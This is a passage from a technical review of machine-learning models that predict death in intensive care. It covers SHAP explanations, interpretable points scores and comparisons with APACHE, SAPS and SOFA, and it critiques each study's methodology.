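| 24 hours | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 72 hours | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Discharge | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At admission, the network did as well in the fifth hospital as in the hospitals where it was developed, but its predictions there improved less as later data were added, possibly because those data depend more on local habits of testing and treatment. Thorsen-Meyer and colleagues report that the external results confirmed their findings. They also describe the calibration as good, whereas none of the 2025 and 2026 studies of attention models measured it.

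In their commentary *Exploiting temporal relationships in the prediction of mortality*, Cosgriff and Celi (2020) question the comparison with SAPS 3, which predicts in-hospital death, not death within 90 days. They also doubt that a 90-day risk is of much use near ICU discharge, when it is too late for the two decisions a rising risk might prompt: changing the treatment or asking the family whether to continue it. This second criticism applies most to the 0.88, which comes from the end of the stay.

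Thorsen-Meyer and colleagues used SHAP to show which inputs drove a patient's predicted risk at any point in the stay. They also compared the 44 inputs with the variables in the original SAPS 3. Cosgriff and Celi think that perhaps the most interesting contribution is the display of how these influences change during the stay. A doctor could see, for example, that the predicted risk depended on the patient's age when they were admitted but now depends on their breathing.

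Thorsen-Meyer and colleagues go further and suggest that the display helps clinicians find aspects of the patient's state or care that they could act on. SHAP can help clinicians choose what to examine, but it can't predict what a change of treatment would do, as with norepinephrine in Zheng and colleagues' model.

The group's next model used far more of the patient record. *Discrete-time survival analysis in the critically ill* (Thorsen-Meyer, Placido and colleagues, 2022) covered 37,355 admissions to ten Danish ICUs, with inputs that included 1,448 medication variables, 738 laboratory variables and free text. The LSTM estimated the chance of surviving 1, 7, 14, 30, 90 and 365 days. There were too many inputs to read individually, so the researchers grouped the SHAP values into nine sources of data, such as medical history, laboratory tests and nursing charts. Age was among the most important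 sources throughout. Medical history mattered less once data from the ICU became available.

The 2022 study measured discrimination with the concordance index, which is similar to the AUROC but takes the time of death into account. The index was 0.72 to 0.73 for predictions at admission and 0.69 to 0.70 at 72 hours, whereas the AUROC in the 2020 study rose over the same period. The two studies used different outcomes and measures. The 2022 study also tested each model only on patients who were still alive when the prediction was made, and these patients may be harder to rank by risk.

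The baseline in the 2022 study was a regression with only age, sex and time already spent in hospital, and its concordance index was 0.66. Beating it by 0.03 to 0.07 with thousands of inputs is a modest result, and the study included no severity score. The predictions were reasonably calibrated but somewhat overestimated the risk of death in the middle of the range.

### Studies from 2026

Many recent ICU papers with SHAP explanations do not use deep networks. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (2026), Karim, Kim and Jeong used SHAP to explain an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its inputs were age, sex and summaries of the vital signs from the first 24 hours. The data covered 51,598 MIMIC-IV patients who were still alive and in the ICU after those 24 hours, 10.3% of whom later died in hospital.

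XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.803 and a Brier score of 0.080, about 14% lower than the 0.093 that would result from giving every patient the average risk. Karim and colleagues did not calculate APACHE, SAPS or SOFA scores, and they present the model as a research tool, not a replacement for them.

At a cut-off of 0.5, XGBoost predicted only 97 of 1,068 deaths (9.1%), whereas ISeeU predicted 75.4%. Most of this gap arises because ISeeU put extra weight on deaths and XGBoost did not, so a cut-off of 0.5 corresponded to a risk of about 9% for ISeeU and about 50% for XGBoost. With a cut-off of 0.10, XGBoost predicted 72.8% of the deaths and had a specificity of 72.7%. ISeeU's specificity was 82.8% at a similar sensitivity, but it also used laboratory values, coma scores and a second day of data.

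The same study shows that weighting can distort predicted risks. Karim and colleagues trained a logistic regression with extra weight on deaths. At a risk threshold of 0.5, it identified 65.1% of deaths, but its Brier score was 0.211, more than twice the score from assigning every patient the average risk (lower is better).

Average breathing rate had the largest SHAP values, followed by age, the first breathing rate, the lowest systolic pressure and the last temperature. Breathing rate takes two of the top three places partly because the researchers entered each vital sign in six forms, including its average and first value. Entering it only once might have changed the ranking. The coma scale, which was prominent in ISeeU, does not appear because it was not an input. A SHAP ranking therefore shows how one model used the inputs its developers gave it, not which signs matter most in intensive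 care.

Millarch, Kaafarani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma*, used a transformer, a type of deep network, instead of decision trees. It predicted death within 30 days for 9,496 Danish trauma patients, from the ambulance to discharge. Many of these patients never needed intensive care. On the newest fifth of the data, its AUROC was 0.905 one hour after first contact and 0.962 with complete records. Its AUROC averaged 0.169 higher than that of TRISS, a standard trauma score, but such scores rely on a patient's first vital signs, while the network updated its predictions as new data came in.

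To keep the network from simply recognizing dying patients, Millarch and colleagues removed the end of the record for everyone who died. They cut the last 10% of short records and the last 2% of records longer than three days, which is about five hours of a ten-day stay. DeepSOFA had no such safeguard.

When a model combines a network with another method, the explanation may cover only one of them. *Time-Series modeling for predicting mortality risk in intensive care unit patients* (a 2026 study of lung inflammation) combines an LSTM with a random forest and presents SHAP as an analysis of the combined model. But according to the figure caption, the rankings come from the random forest, so they may show little about how the LSTM used the earlier hours.

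Even with a faithful ranking, clinicians must work out how the listed values fit together. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) argues that a list of variables is not a clinical explanation, and examines whether a large language model can write a plausible account that agrees with the SHAP values. A fluent account could make a poor attribution more convincing, because the reader would no longer see the numbers behind it.

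## Retrospective studies of models interpretable by construction

A clinician who relies on a post hoc explanation has to trust both the network and the method that explains it. A model that is interpretable by construction needs no such method, because people can read its calculation directly, as they can a sum of points. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such a model must be less accurate. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) wrote in *RETAIN*, which introduced two-level attention for medical records, that developers typically have to choose between accurate black boxes, such as recurrent networks, and more readable but less accurate models, such as logistic regression.

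### Rudin's argument

The best-known critic of this view is Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes instead of building readable models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm. She gave two main reasons in a 2020 talk with the same title (Rudin, 2020). The first is that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and can mislead, whereas a readable model's explanation is faithful because it is the calculation itself. The second is that readable models "do not seem to lose accuracy" in high-stakes decisions, and may even gain some, because people who understand a model can find and fix its faults.

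In lecture slides, Rudin (2021) defines a black box as a formula that is either too complicated to understand or proprietary. By that definition, APACHE III was a black box while its equations were secret, even though it was a regression model.

In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, a readable rule exposed the misleading asthma pattern, but the neural networks were clearly more accurate than the logistic regression the researchers chose. Researchers have since tried at least four ways to narrow this gap in accuracy.

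### Mimic learning: trees that copy a network

In mimic learning, developers train a network and then train a more readable model to reproduce its predictions. *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to data from 398 children in intensive care with acute lung injury, 80 of whom died.

The simple model that copies the network is trained on the network's predicted risks instead of outcomes. Suppose two children both survived, but the network gave one a 4% risk of death and the other 45%. In training on outcomes, both children would have the same label. The copy is trained on the two different risks, so each patient provides more information. This may be why a simple model can learn more from a network than from the original data.

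Che and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees to copy a neural network. The first small decision tree makes a rough prediction, and each later tree predicts the error that remains. If the network gives a child a 45% risk and the first tree predicts 30%, the second tree is trained to predict the missing 15 points. In one version the trees copied the network's own predictions, and in another they copied those of a simpler classifier that used the features the network had learned.

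Che, Purushotham and Liu report in the published version, *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction*, that the trees predicted both death and days without a ventilator as well as deep networks did, and better than existing methods. The study was too small to establish a modest difference, since with 80 deaths among 398 patients, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.75 is roughly 0.68 to 0.82.

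The copy may also be hard to read. A doctor can follow a single tree from top to bottom, but not the sum of hundreds. XGBoost is such a sum, and Karim and colleagues needed SHAP to explain theirs. According to the review *Demystifying the Black Box*, Che and colleagues interpreted their trees partly with feature rankings and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one input changes. *Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series* (2021) classes mimic learning as a post hoc explanation. That is right if the hospital keeps using the network, because the trees only approximate it. If the hospital uses the trees instead, they are the model itself, though there are still too many of them to follow.

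*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) extracted 10 decision rules from 1,000 boosted trees that predicted how long 21,023 MIMIC-III admissions would last. The trees explained 32% of the variation in length of stay and the rules 31%, compared with 21% for a single decision tree. Length of stay is a different outcome from death, but the result suggests that a few rules can sometimes keep most of a large model's accuracy.

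### A network that predicts through organ failure

Another way is to make the network pass through concepts that doctors already use. Kumar, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction*, first released in 2021, used the six organ scores in SOFA. At each hour, their network predicts the worst score each organ will reach in the next 24 hours, scaled from 0 to 1. It also gives each organ a relevance between 0 and 1. The function σ, which DeepSOFA uses in its gates, then turns the weighted sum into a risk:

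Risk of death within 24 hours = σ(sum over the six organs of relevance × predicted organ score)

Suppose the network predicts 0.75 for the lungs with a relevance of 0.8, 0.5 for the circulation with a relevance of 0.6, 0.25 for the kidneys with a relevance of 0.4, and 0 for the rest. The sum is 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 1.0, and the risk is 73%.

The published formula can't be complete. None of its terms can be negative, so the lowest possible sum is 0, which gives a patient with no organ failure a 50% risk of death. The program may subtract a constant that the paper omits.

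Kumar and colleagues trained everything together by minimizing one loss:

Loss = 1 × death loss + 10 × concept loss + 0.001 × gap loss

The death loss is the standard penalty for an inaccurate predicted risk of death. The concept loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual organ scores, and it keeps the "kidney" output representing kidney function. The gap loss measures errors made by another recurrent network inside the model, which fills in missing values. It has a tiny weight because the variables measured most often would otherwise dominate training.

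The data came from 22,944 MIMIC-IV stays of more than 48 hours, 8.9% of which ended in death in hospital. To measure the cost of the explanation, Kumar and colleagues trained the same network without the organ scores and relevances. This is a good design, but they report the results inconsistently:

| Where reported | Measure | With concepts | Without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | AUROC | 0.923 | 0.909 |
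| Chart | AUROC | 0.909 | 0.922 |
| Text | AUPRC | 0.224 | 0.227 |
| Chart | AUPRC | 0.348 | 0.406 |

They conclude that the concepts do not affect performance, because the differences reported in the text are not statistically significant. If the chart is right, the concepts lower AUROC by 0.013 and AUPRC by 0.058. Only about 300 patients in the test set died, so the lack of significance does not rule out a small loss in performance.

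The explanation is only partly readable. A doctor can check a predicted kidney score against what happens the next day, but the relevances come from layers that nobody can read. Two patients with identical predicted organ scores can get different risks, and the explanation doesn't show why. The relevances can also carry information about age or diagnosis that is unrelated to the organ they are attached to. For the patient in the published example, who died after 80 hours, the network gave most relevance to the liver for the first 20 hours and then to the kidneys. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the organ scores themselves can mislead, since high bilirubin can come from the gallbladder or damaged red blood cells as well as the liver.

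Concepts can also describe how an illness develops. *Think as a Doctor* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProtoDoctor, a network that compares each patient with typical clinical courses learned from data. One course combines a persistently low coma score with long periods of very slow breathing. The network measures how strongly each course is present and adjusts the risk for the patient's demographic group. Li and colleagues report that it predicted death more accurately than earlier interpretable models.

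### Learned summaries of the first day

Severity scores reduce a day of measurements to the worst value. In *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data*, Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) also used summaries, but set their details during training. They calculated 13 kinds of summary for each of 28 vital signs and laboratory values, including its average, its slope, how often staff measured it, and the share of time it spent above or below a threshold. A logistic regression then predicted death from these summaries, the latest values and basic facts such as age.

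The difficulty lies in learning the threshold. Training improves a number by checking whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss. Moving a threshold slightly usually leaves the count of hours below it unchanged, so training gets no signal. Johnson and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

Contribution of one hour = σ((threshold − value) / 0.1)

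With standardized values and a threshold of −1, an hour at −1.5 counts as 0.99, an hour at −1.2 as 0.88 and an hour at −0.9 as 0.27, so even a small change in the threshold changes the total. The same method is used to learn how many of the most recent hours each summary should cover.

They tested the method on 11,035 MIMIC-III patients, 15.2% of whom died in hospital, using the first 24 hours of data:

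| Model | AUROC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, latest values only | 0.863 | 0.008 |
| Logistic regression, all hourly values | 0.867 | 0.012 |
| Summaries over the whole day | 0.882 | 0.006 |
| Summaries over learned periods | 0.887 | 0.006 |
| LSTM | 0.900 | 0.022 |

The summaries closed about 60% of the gap between a regression on hourly values and the LSTM. The remaining gap of 0.013 is smaller than the standard error of the LSTM's result, so it may be due to chance. The study included only stays of 24 to 72 hours, so the figures may not apply to all ICU patients. A doctor predicting at hour 24 doesn't know who will leave by hour 72. Johnson and colleagues also gave deaths extra weight in training. With 15.2% mortality, balancing the outcomes would turn a true risk of 10% into a predicted 38%, and they report no correction.

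Most of the important summaries make clinical sense. Risk rose with the time a patient's coma score was below 6.08 and with the time oxygen saturation was below 92.4%. But four of the top summaries involve the coma score: its average, its latest value, the time below the threshold and how often staff measured it. When a patient wakes up, at least three of these change together, so no single coefficient shows the effect of waking up. The learned periods also sometimes depended on their starting values in training, so "hours 7 to 24" is not reliable evidence of when the coma score matters.

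### Sparse scores from Rudin's group

An additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

Log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(heart rate) + …

Anyone can plot the curves and check them for mistakes. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) had clinicians inspect such curves for a model that predicts readmission to the ICU within three days. If each curve changes only in whole-number steps, the model becomes a points score.

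*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023), from Rudin's group, presents GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that builds such scores from data. The user sets a maximum number of variables and of steps. The algorithm finds a good solution with fractional weights, searches for others that are almost as accurate, and then rounds the weights to whole numbers. Doctors can choose among the resulting scores, and can also require that the points never fall as, for example, bilirubin rises. Such constraints improved accuracy in hospitals outside the training data, in line with Rudin's claim that understanding a model can help improve it.

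One of the scores uses 15 variables. Being over 80 adds 13 points and being on a ventilator adds 9. A total of 50 points means a 12.7% risk of death, and 67 points means 50%.

Zhu and colleagues trained the scores on 30,238 MIMIC-III patients and tested them on eICU. Their comparison included OASIS, a 10-variable score that other researchers built with search algorithms in 2013. The last column gives the ratio of observed to expected deaths.

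| Model | Variables | AUROC in eICU | Observed/expected, women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.844 | 0.99 and 1.03 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.805 | 0.92 and 0.94 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.859 | 1.00 and 1.05 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.844 | 0.53 and 0.52 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.864 | 1.00 and 1.06 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | 0.871 | 0.72 and 0.73 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | 0.873 | 0.80 and 0.82 |

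The 15-variable score ranked patients better than SAPS II, and APACHE IVa ranked them slightly better than any of the new scores. SAPS II and the new scores differed more in calibration. SAPS II predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred, while the new scores were within about 6%. APACHE IV probably requires less work than one would expect from its 142 variables, since many of them are likely to be diagnosis categories, of which a clinician picks one. But Zhu and colleagues couldn't calculate APACHE IV in MIMIC-III, because the database lacks the admission diagnoses it needs.

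They compared their scores with SOFA only in patients with particular diseases. In eICU patients with sepsis, the 10-variable score had an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.726 for SOFA. The gain over SOFA was 0.05 to 0.07 in all four disease groups.

### SOFA re-weighted by machine learning

GroupFasterRisk builds a score from scratch. In *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*, Dueñas-Ruiz, Manzano Nieves and colleagues (2026) instead kept SOFA's organ systems and learned new cut-points and point values, using first-day data from eICU to predict death in the ICU.

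The method finds cut-points by fitting a small decision tree to each variable separately, choosing the values that best separate patients who died from survivors. It tries two to five intervals per variable, tests each option on held-out patients, and adds an interval only if that improves the predictions by a set minimum.

The second stage assigns the points. For almost every variable, Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues required that the points never fall as the patient gets worse, so each interval gets the previous interval's points plus a step that can't be negative. For example, three steps of 2 give creatinine's intervals 0, 2, 4 and 6 points. The method optimizes the steps together, rounds the results to whole numbers, then tries raising or lowering each one by 1 and keeps any change that helps. This stage gave deaths extra weight, but a final regression on unweighted data converted the total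 points to a risk, which avoids the inflated risks described earlier.

The next table applies the new score to the invented woman with pneumonia, counting her mask ventilation as mechanical ventilation. The reference score is the version of SOFA that the researchers used for comparison.

| Item | Her value | Reference score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial oxygen divided by the share of oxygen she breathes | 140 mm Hg | 3 | 4 |
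| Mechanical ventilation | Yes | Included above | 3 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 62 mm Hg | 3 | 0 |
| Norepinephrine | Yes | Included above | 6 |
| Platelets | 130,000 per µL | 1 | 0 |
| Creatinine | 1.7 mg/dL | 1 | 6 |
| Bilirubin | 1.0 mg/dL | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **9 of 24** | **21 of 71** |

Her creatinine now adds as many points as her norepinephrine. Her coma score adds none, because the new score gives 9 points for a coma score of 3 or 4 and 0 for anything higher. A deeply unconscious patient with a coma score of 5 therefore gets the same 0 points as someone fully alert. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues say that the cut-points do not redefine organ dysfunction and that the score is not meant to replace SOFA for describing it.

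The main analysis covered 14,848 patients from 153 hospitals, 17.0% of whom died in the ICU. The researchers divided the hospitals into ten groups and tested the method on each group after training it on the other nine.

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 0.751 | 0.393 |
| Logistic regression | 0.775 | 0.438 |
| AutoScore | 0.810 | 0.490 |
| New score | 0.811 | 0.495 |
| XGBoost | 0.818 | 0.510 |

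The new score beat the reference in all ten groups of hospitals. AutoScore, an existing program that builds points scores from scratch, did just as well, so keeping SOFA's structure made no difference to accuracy. The Brier score improved from 0.123 to 0.112, and the total number of predicted deaths was very close to the actual number. However, several measures of the gap between predicted and observed risks were slightly worse than the reference score's, and the researchers do not claim better calibration.

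The gain of 0.06 in AUROC is over a substitute for standard SOFA, which the researchers could not calculate because they had no usable drug doses and too few urine measurements. The substitute gives no points for circulation if the recorded blood pressure is above 70 mm Hg, even if the patient is receiving norepinephrine, which earns at least 3 points in standard SOFA. If the invented patient's recorded pressure had been 72, her reference score would have dropped from 9 to 6, while her new score would have stayed at 21.

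This probably affected many patients, because the database stores the day's most abnormal pressure, whether high or low, and in about a quarter of patients that value was 130 or higher. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a flaw in the substitute rather than from better cut-points.

The patients were also unusual, because Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues excluded 90% of the available stays for missing a measurement, most often arterial oxygen or bilirubin. Only 4.5% of the excluded patients died. When the researchers allowed one missing measurement and replaced it with a normal value, the sample grew to 61,469 stays and the typical gain in AUROC fell to 0.037.

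The researchers list other limits. All the data came from one American database, from 2014 and 2015, and nobody has yet tested the score on another. The score uses only data from the first day, and the researchers couldn't compare it with SOFA-2. They call for external and prospective validation before any clinical use.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Three of these studies compared a readable or partly readable model with a more complex one on the same patients. For the study by Kumar and colleagues, the table uses the chart's figures, which are less favorable to their model.

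| Study | More readable model | More complex model | Difference in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Network with organ scores, 0.909 | Same network without them, 0.922 | 0.013 |
| Johnson and colleagues | Regression on learned summaries, 0.887 | LSTM, 0.900 | 0.013 |
| Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues | Points score, 0.811 | XGBoost, 0.818 | 0.007 |

These differences are small, and better ways of summarizing the data made a larger one. In the study by Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues, replacing ordinary logistic regression with learned cut-points raised the AUROC by 0.036, and moving on to XGBoost added only 0.007. An ordinary regression assumes that each extra unit of creatinine adds the same amount to the log-odds. This assumption may largely explain why interpretable models did so much worse in older comparisons.

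These tests may have given the complex models too little data. XGBoost received one value per variable for the first day. Zhu and colleagues found that their scores were about as accurate as complex models, with about a thousandth of the complexity, but those models also used summaries instead of the hourly record. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017) found that deep networks consistently outperformed other machine-learning methods and the ICU scores in MIMIC-III, especially when they received a large number of raw time series. Johnson and colleagues' comparison comes closest to testing whether more detailed data would help, because their LSTM received 28 variables hour by hour. It may have been slightly better than the models that used summaries, but it had only one day of data.

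A points score can't use the free text in a nurse's note until someone turns it into a variable. Using notes alone, ISeeU2 ranked patients better than SAPS II did, but Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez did not test it against a readable model that used the same notes. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the notes and how much from the network.

These studies support Rudin's claim fairly well for predictions from a few dozen first-day measurements, where using an interpretable model seems to lower AUROC by about 0.01 or less. They did not measure this difference for long stays, hundreds of variables or clinical notes.

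## Comparisons on equal terms with APACHE, SAPS and SOFA

A hospital that already calculates a severity score needs to know what a network would add. Most of the studies described so far can't show this, because they took the score's results from other papers or gave the network more information than the score. A fair comparison tests both on the same patients, for the same outcome, at the same point in the stay and with the same information. Researchers also have to recalibrate the score to local patients, because a network learns the local death rate in training. Dropping any of these conditions usually favors the network.

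### What goes wrong without each condition

A score's AUROC can vary widely between groups of patients, even within one hospital. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found that in Boston, SOFA-2 had an AUROC of 0.82 for patients with Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and 0.73 for patients with Medicare (which mainly covers people over 65). This difference is larger than DeepSOFA's gain over SOFA in either hospital. A network tested mostly on younger patients could therefore have a higher AUROC than a score tested mostly on older ones without predicting death any better.

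A score can look badly calibrated when it is tested against a different outcome from the one it predicts. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (2026), a review, describes a Polish registry in which APACHE II predicted a mortality of 47%. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 0.93, so about 44% of the patients died. The registry counted deaths in the ICU, whereas APACHE II predicts death in hospital. Three more deaths per 100 patients between leaving the ICU and leaving hospital would bring the ratio to about 1. A network trained on ICU deaths would predict the registry's average mortality correctly, while APACHE II would appear to overestimate it.

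The timing of predictions matters because those made on the first day become less accurate over time. In *Survival prediction in intensive-care units based on aggregation of long-term disease history*, Nielsen, Thorsen-Meyer and colleagues (2019) trained a network on data from before admission and from the first 24 hours in the ICU. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.410 at 24 hours, but the same predictions had an MCC of only 0.242 for patients who were still in the ICU after 14 days. First-day scores probably lose accuracy in the same way. Comparing a network that updates hourly on day 14 with a SAPS II score from day 1 therefore gives the network almost two weeks of extra data.

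Adding information to a score can raise its AUROC without a neural network. *Prognostic impact of sepsis-induced coagulopathy on mortality and clinical outcomes* tested a blood-clotting score that predicted in-hospital death poorly by itself, with an AUROC of 0.619, but adding it to APACHE II raised the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.786. If a network uses measurements that are missing from the score it is compared with, some of its gain may come from those measurements.

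An old score also needs recalibration before anyone judges its predicted risks. In the eICU comparison by Zhu and colleagues, SAPS II predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred, which is unsurprising for an equation from 1993. Halving its predicted odds would turn a 20% risk into 11% and remove much of the error. This correction needs only one number from local data. It is therefore easy for a network to be better calibrated than an uncorrected SAPS II.

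### The Swedish registry study

Holmgren, Andersson and colleagues (2019) made the cleanest comparison in *Artificial neural networks improve and simplify intensive care mortality prognostication*, using 217,289 first-time adult admissions from Sweden's national intensive care registry between 2009 and 2017. They left out heart and chest surgery units, which use a different scoring system. The network received only the SAPS 3 variables, which staff had recorded within an hour of admission, so it had no later measurements.

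The outcome was death within 30 days, which occurred in 18.5% of the patients. The original SAPS 3 predicts in-hospital death, but Holmgren and colleagues used a Swedish version, recalibrated in 2016 to predict 30-day mortality. The comparison therefore used the same patients, outcome, timing and variables for the score and the network, and the score was already adjusted for Swedish patients.

Holmgren and colleagues set aside 36,214 admissions, a random sixth of the total, for testing. They used the rest to build 200 networks with two hidden layers of varying size and chose the best by cross-validation. They also looked for the smallest set of inputs with which a network could match SAPS 3, and found one with eight: age, level of consciousness, a neurological reason for admission, a cardiovascular reason for admission, cancer, temperature, blood pH and white blood cell count.

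| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS 3, Swedish version | 0.850 | 0.110 | 0.27 |
| Network, eight inputs | 0.851 | 0.106 | 0.30 |
| Network, all SAPS 3 inputs | 0.889 | 0.096 | 0.36 |

The last column follows from the death rate, since giving every patient an 18.5% risk would produce a Brier score of 0.151. SAPS 3 put 15% of the pairs of patients in the wrong order and the full network 11%, so the network made about a quarter fewer ranking errors. Its AUROC was also higher in each of the nine main diagnoses, with gains ranging from 0.032 for bleeding in the digestive tract to 0.055 for head injury. Its predicted risks were more accurate than those of SAPS 3 mainly for risks above 70%.

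The comparison is still unequal in two ways. First, recalibration changes how a SAPS 3 total converts to a risk, but not the points that make up the total. Those points were derived from 16,784 patients in an international study published in 2005, whereas the network was trained on 181,075 Swedish patients and tested on others from the same registry and years. Second, SAPS 3 sorts measurements into bands, so it can give the same points to two patients with somewhat different creatinine values, while a network that uses the values themselves can distinguish between them.

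SAPS 3 predicted too few deaths among older patients and too many among younger ones, and the neural network corrected most of this error. Holmgren and colleagues think this correction may well have been the main reason the network performed better. But a statistician could also correct the error simply by refitting the SAPS 3 age points to Swedish data.

Holmgren and colleagues didn't test a refitted regression, yet they conclude that hospitals should abandon models based on logistic regression in favor of machine learning. Their results show only that one regression, with points from 2005, did worse than a network trained on local patients. They also cite another group's seven-variable regression, which had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.85 for their eight-input network. But that regression predicted death within 90 days in different patients, whereas their main analysis compares models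 on the same patients and the same outcome.

### Ten years of disease history

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether including illnesses from years before admission improves the prediction. They linked ten years of hospital diagnoses from Danish registries, which cover the whole population, to 10,368 admissions in three Copenhagen-area hospitals. A third of the patients died in hospital. The researchers trained simple networks, with at most one hidden layer, on equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived.

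| Model | AUROC, in-hospital death | MCC, in-hospital death | MCC, death within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE II | 0.720 | 0.300 | 0.285 |
| Network with age, sex and disease history | 0.732 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| SAPS II | 0.742 | 0.347 | 0.325 |
| Network with history and ICU data | 0.792 | 0.391 | 0.410 |

The network in the second row used no ICU measurements, yet it ranked patients about as well as the two scores. The test set had 1,556 admissions and 518 deaths, so each AUROC has a margin of error of nearly 0.03, and the first three rows are hard to tell apart. Disease history also has the practical advantage of being available before a patient reaches the ICU, and predictions based on it barely deteriorated during the stay.

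The combined network's MCC was higher than that of SAPS II by 0.044 for in-hospital death, which SAPS II was built to predict, and by 0.085 for death within 90 days. The paper's main chart shows the 90-day results.

It is also unclear what produced the gain. The combined network received the disease history, 44 variables from SAPS II and APACHE II, the time already spent in hospital, the type of admission, and a code for the hospital. Nielsen and colleagues didn't train a network on the 44 variables alone. An AUROC of 0.78 for such a network would mean that the history added very little, while 0.74 would mean that it accounted for nearly all of the gain. The code for one particular hospital, a kind of input the scores lacked, was among the ten most influential inputs and may have let the network adjust to that hospital's death rate.

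Nielsen and colleagues also write that their model makes fewer false predictions of death than earlier ones, citing its higher positive predictive value. But their patients died much more often than those in most ICU studies, and a higher death rate by itself raises positive predictive value.

### More data, a flexible model or new weights

A model can outperform a severity score for three reasons: it uses information the score doesn't have, it can represent curved relationships and combinations of variables, or its weights were fitted to local patients. To separate these effects, researchers need intermediate models that change one thing at a time. Dueñas-Ruiz and colleagues came close to this in their test of a re-weighted SOFA, because they compared several models on the same eICU patients and first-day measurements.

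XGBoost's AUROC was 0.067 higher than that of the researchers' version of SOFA. Fitting new weights with a logistic regression accounts for 0.024 of this gain, and giving each variable its own curve accounts for another 0.036. Only the remaining 0.007 requires a model too complex to print on a page. The gain from new weights is probably overstated, because this version of SOFA missed some patients on norepinephrine. Still, the pattern is consistent with Holmgren and colleagues' remark about age. In Sweden, a regression with refitted curves might have recovered much of the network's gain of 0.039.

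Two older studies, which Holmgren and colleagues summarize, suggest the same. Pirracchio and colleagues (2015) tried 12 algorithms, including a neural network, on 24,508 patients in MIMIC-II, an earlier version of the Boston database. The best, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.82 for APACHE II. Kim and colleagues tested machine learning on 23,446 patients in Kentucky and matched APACHE III's AUROC of 0.87 using 15 variables. The two studies had different patients, so this is weak evidence, but it makes sense that APACHE II was easier to beat. Experts chose its weights in the 1980s, whereas the developers of APACHE III fitted theirs to data.

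A flexible model may contribute more when it can use the whole record. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) compared a network that processes clinical events in order with a baseline that uses the events but ignores their order. With the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV data, the network's internal representation of the patient gave an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.864 for the baseline. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* likewise found that networks gained most from raw time series. No severity score uses the sequence of events, so this part of a network's advantage is real, but a comparison with SAPS II alone would not separate it from the effects of other differences between the models.

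### Severity scores as inputs

Some researchers put severity scores into a model and then report that the model outperforms those scores. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an explainable machine learning model for mortality prediction*, studied 1,120 ICU admissions of patients with lung cancer in MIMIC-IV, 21.3% of whom died in hospital. Their final model has five inputs: SOFA, SAPS II, OASIS, an index of chronic illness, and the patient's lowest oxygen saturation.

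This model had an AUROC of 0.791 on 335 test patients, compared with 0.749 for SOFA, 0.719 for SAPS II and 0.678 for OASIS. Xia and colleagues conclude that it outperforms traditional severity scores. But SOFA is one of the model's inputs, so the model can match SOFA by ignoring the others and can hardly do worse in training. The result shows that three scores and two other variables contain more information than one score. That can be useful to know, and the study of blood clotting made this kind of comparison explicit by reporting what its score added to APACHE II.

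A model that has learned chance patterns can do worse on new patients than one of its own inputs. Xia and colleagues tried eight kinds of model with the same five inputs, including SOFA, and six of them had a lower AUROC than SOFA alone. The neural network had an AUROC of 0.726 and a calibration slope of 0.289, so its predicted risks were far too extreme. Logistic regression, the method behind SAPS II, performed best. The study therefore provides no evidence that a more flexible model improves on the scores.

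The oxygen input is also a problem because it is the lowest value of the entire ICU stay, which is not known until the stay ends. In a patient who dies in the ICU, it may come from the final hours.

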